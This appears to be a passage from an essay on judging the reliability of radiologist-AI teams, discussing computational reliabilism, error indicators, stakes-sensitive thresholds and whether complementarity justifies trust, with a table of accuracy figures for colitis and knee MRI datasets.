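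The remaining problem Alvarado raises is that people may be unable to tell why an opaque system failed. Ferrario and colleagues respond by proposing monitoring, rules for referring difficult cases, and control of updates. With these measures, staff can detect that a team has begun to miss more fractures, but they may still have to examine the system to find out why.

Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, suggests tracing serious errors back to an indicator that was inadequate, incorrect or missing:

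- An indicator is inadequate if it holds only under certain conditions. A face recognition system may have an excellent record until people start wearing surgical masks.
- An indicator is incorrect if it is the wrong kind of evidence, like the high accuracy of the network that labelled people as criminals.
- An indicator is missing if nobody checked something important. One system wrongly flagged a patient as a drug abuser because it counted her pets' prescriptions as hers.

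The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that a single grave error can destroy a system's claim to be reliable, even if it hardly changes the average. Durán replies that some errors are bad luck, and proposes running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the error comes back, it is probably systematic. This test is harder to apply to a human-AI team, because a radiologist may remember the scan, and a colleague who reads it instead may make different mistakes.

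### How to weigh the indicators

Ferrario and colleagues give no formula for combining the indicators. They say the weights depend on the context, the purpose and the values of the people who manage the process, and can change. This is realistic, but it means that two regulators could read the same checklist and disagree, and the theory would not show who was right. One might approve a team with excellent accuracy and weak audits, while the other might prefer a slightly less accurate team with strong audits.

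Computational reliabilism also doesn't set a threshold for being reliable enough. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes. They use a familiar example from philosophy, in which someone remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays and decides to deposit a cheque then. That memory may be enough if a late deposit would mean a small fine, but not if it would be disastrous.

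In medicine, how bad each error is can sometimes settle the question. Suppose a missed fracture is 20 times as bad as the inconvenience of a second scan, and a second scan would reliably show the break. The second scan is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a break is above 1 in 20. The patient should therefore have one if the radiologist's finding of "no break" is right 90% of the time, but she can go home if it is right 98% of the time.

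Such a calculation needs an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. Audits and training affect the decision by making that estimate more or less credible, so they should not just add points to a total score. A strong audit that finds 90% accuracy is a good reason to believe that figure, but it does not make the team more accurate.

### Whether beating both members shows reliability

Reliability is how often a team is right, while complementarity compares that accuracy with its members'. Suppose one team scores 90% by combining members who score 70% and 80%, and another scores 90% by copying an AI that scores 90%. A patient who knows only these figures has no more reason to believe the first team than the second. Once she knows a team's accuracy, learning that it outperformed its members doesn't make its answer more likely to be right.

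Ferrario and colleagues accept that complementarity is only a relative measure, but argue that a history of it supports the claim that the process would have been less reliable if either member had acted alone. They are right, but the same can be said of a poor team whose members do even worse alone. A history of complementarity therefore helps a hospital decide whether to keep the team, but gives a patient little reason to believe what the team tells her.

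Ferrario and colleagues also see a history of complementarity as evidence that people and AI divide the work in a useful way. If so, when an update makes the AI worse, a team that achieved complementarity by correcting the AI's errors might cope better than one that copies its AI. But it might cope badly if the radiologist has learned to spot the old version's mistakes and the new version makes different ones. Ferrario and colleagues offer no data on this. Records of how often radiologists catch the AI's errors would be more direct evidence than past complementarity.

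Complementarity supports a more specific conclusion when the team's answer differs from the AI's. A team can beat the AI on yes-or-no questions only if it is right in more than half of those cases, as the counts of right and wrong overrides showed.

Last year's win shows that when radiologists at this hospital overruled the AI, they were right more often than not. This is useful to the patient with the wrist scan, because her radiologist did so. But the 90% average is too optimistic for her, and she should instead use the 75% figure for scans on which the radiologist overruled the AI.

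The counts from two of the medical datasets described earlier show the same difference:

| | Ulcerative colitis | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | Yes | No |
| Team right overall | 84% | 77% |
| Team right when it agreed with the AI | 91% | 91% |
| Team right when it overruled the AI | 60% | 45% |

In both datasets, a final decision that matched the AI's answer was right about nine times in ten. When the two differed, the colitis team was right more often than the AI, while in the knee MRI data the AI was right slightly more often than the radiologists. A hospital that keeps these records can tell patients how often past decisions were right in situations like theirs, and can order another test when a radiologist overrules the AI and an error would be serious.
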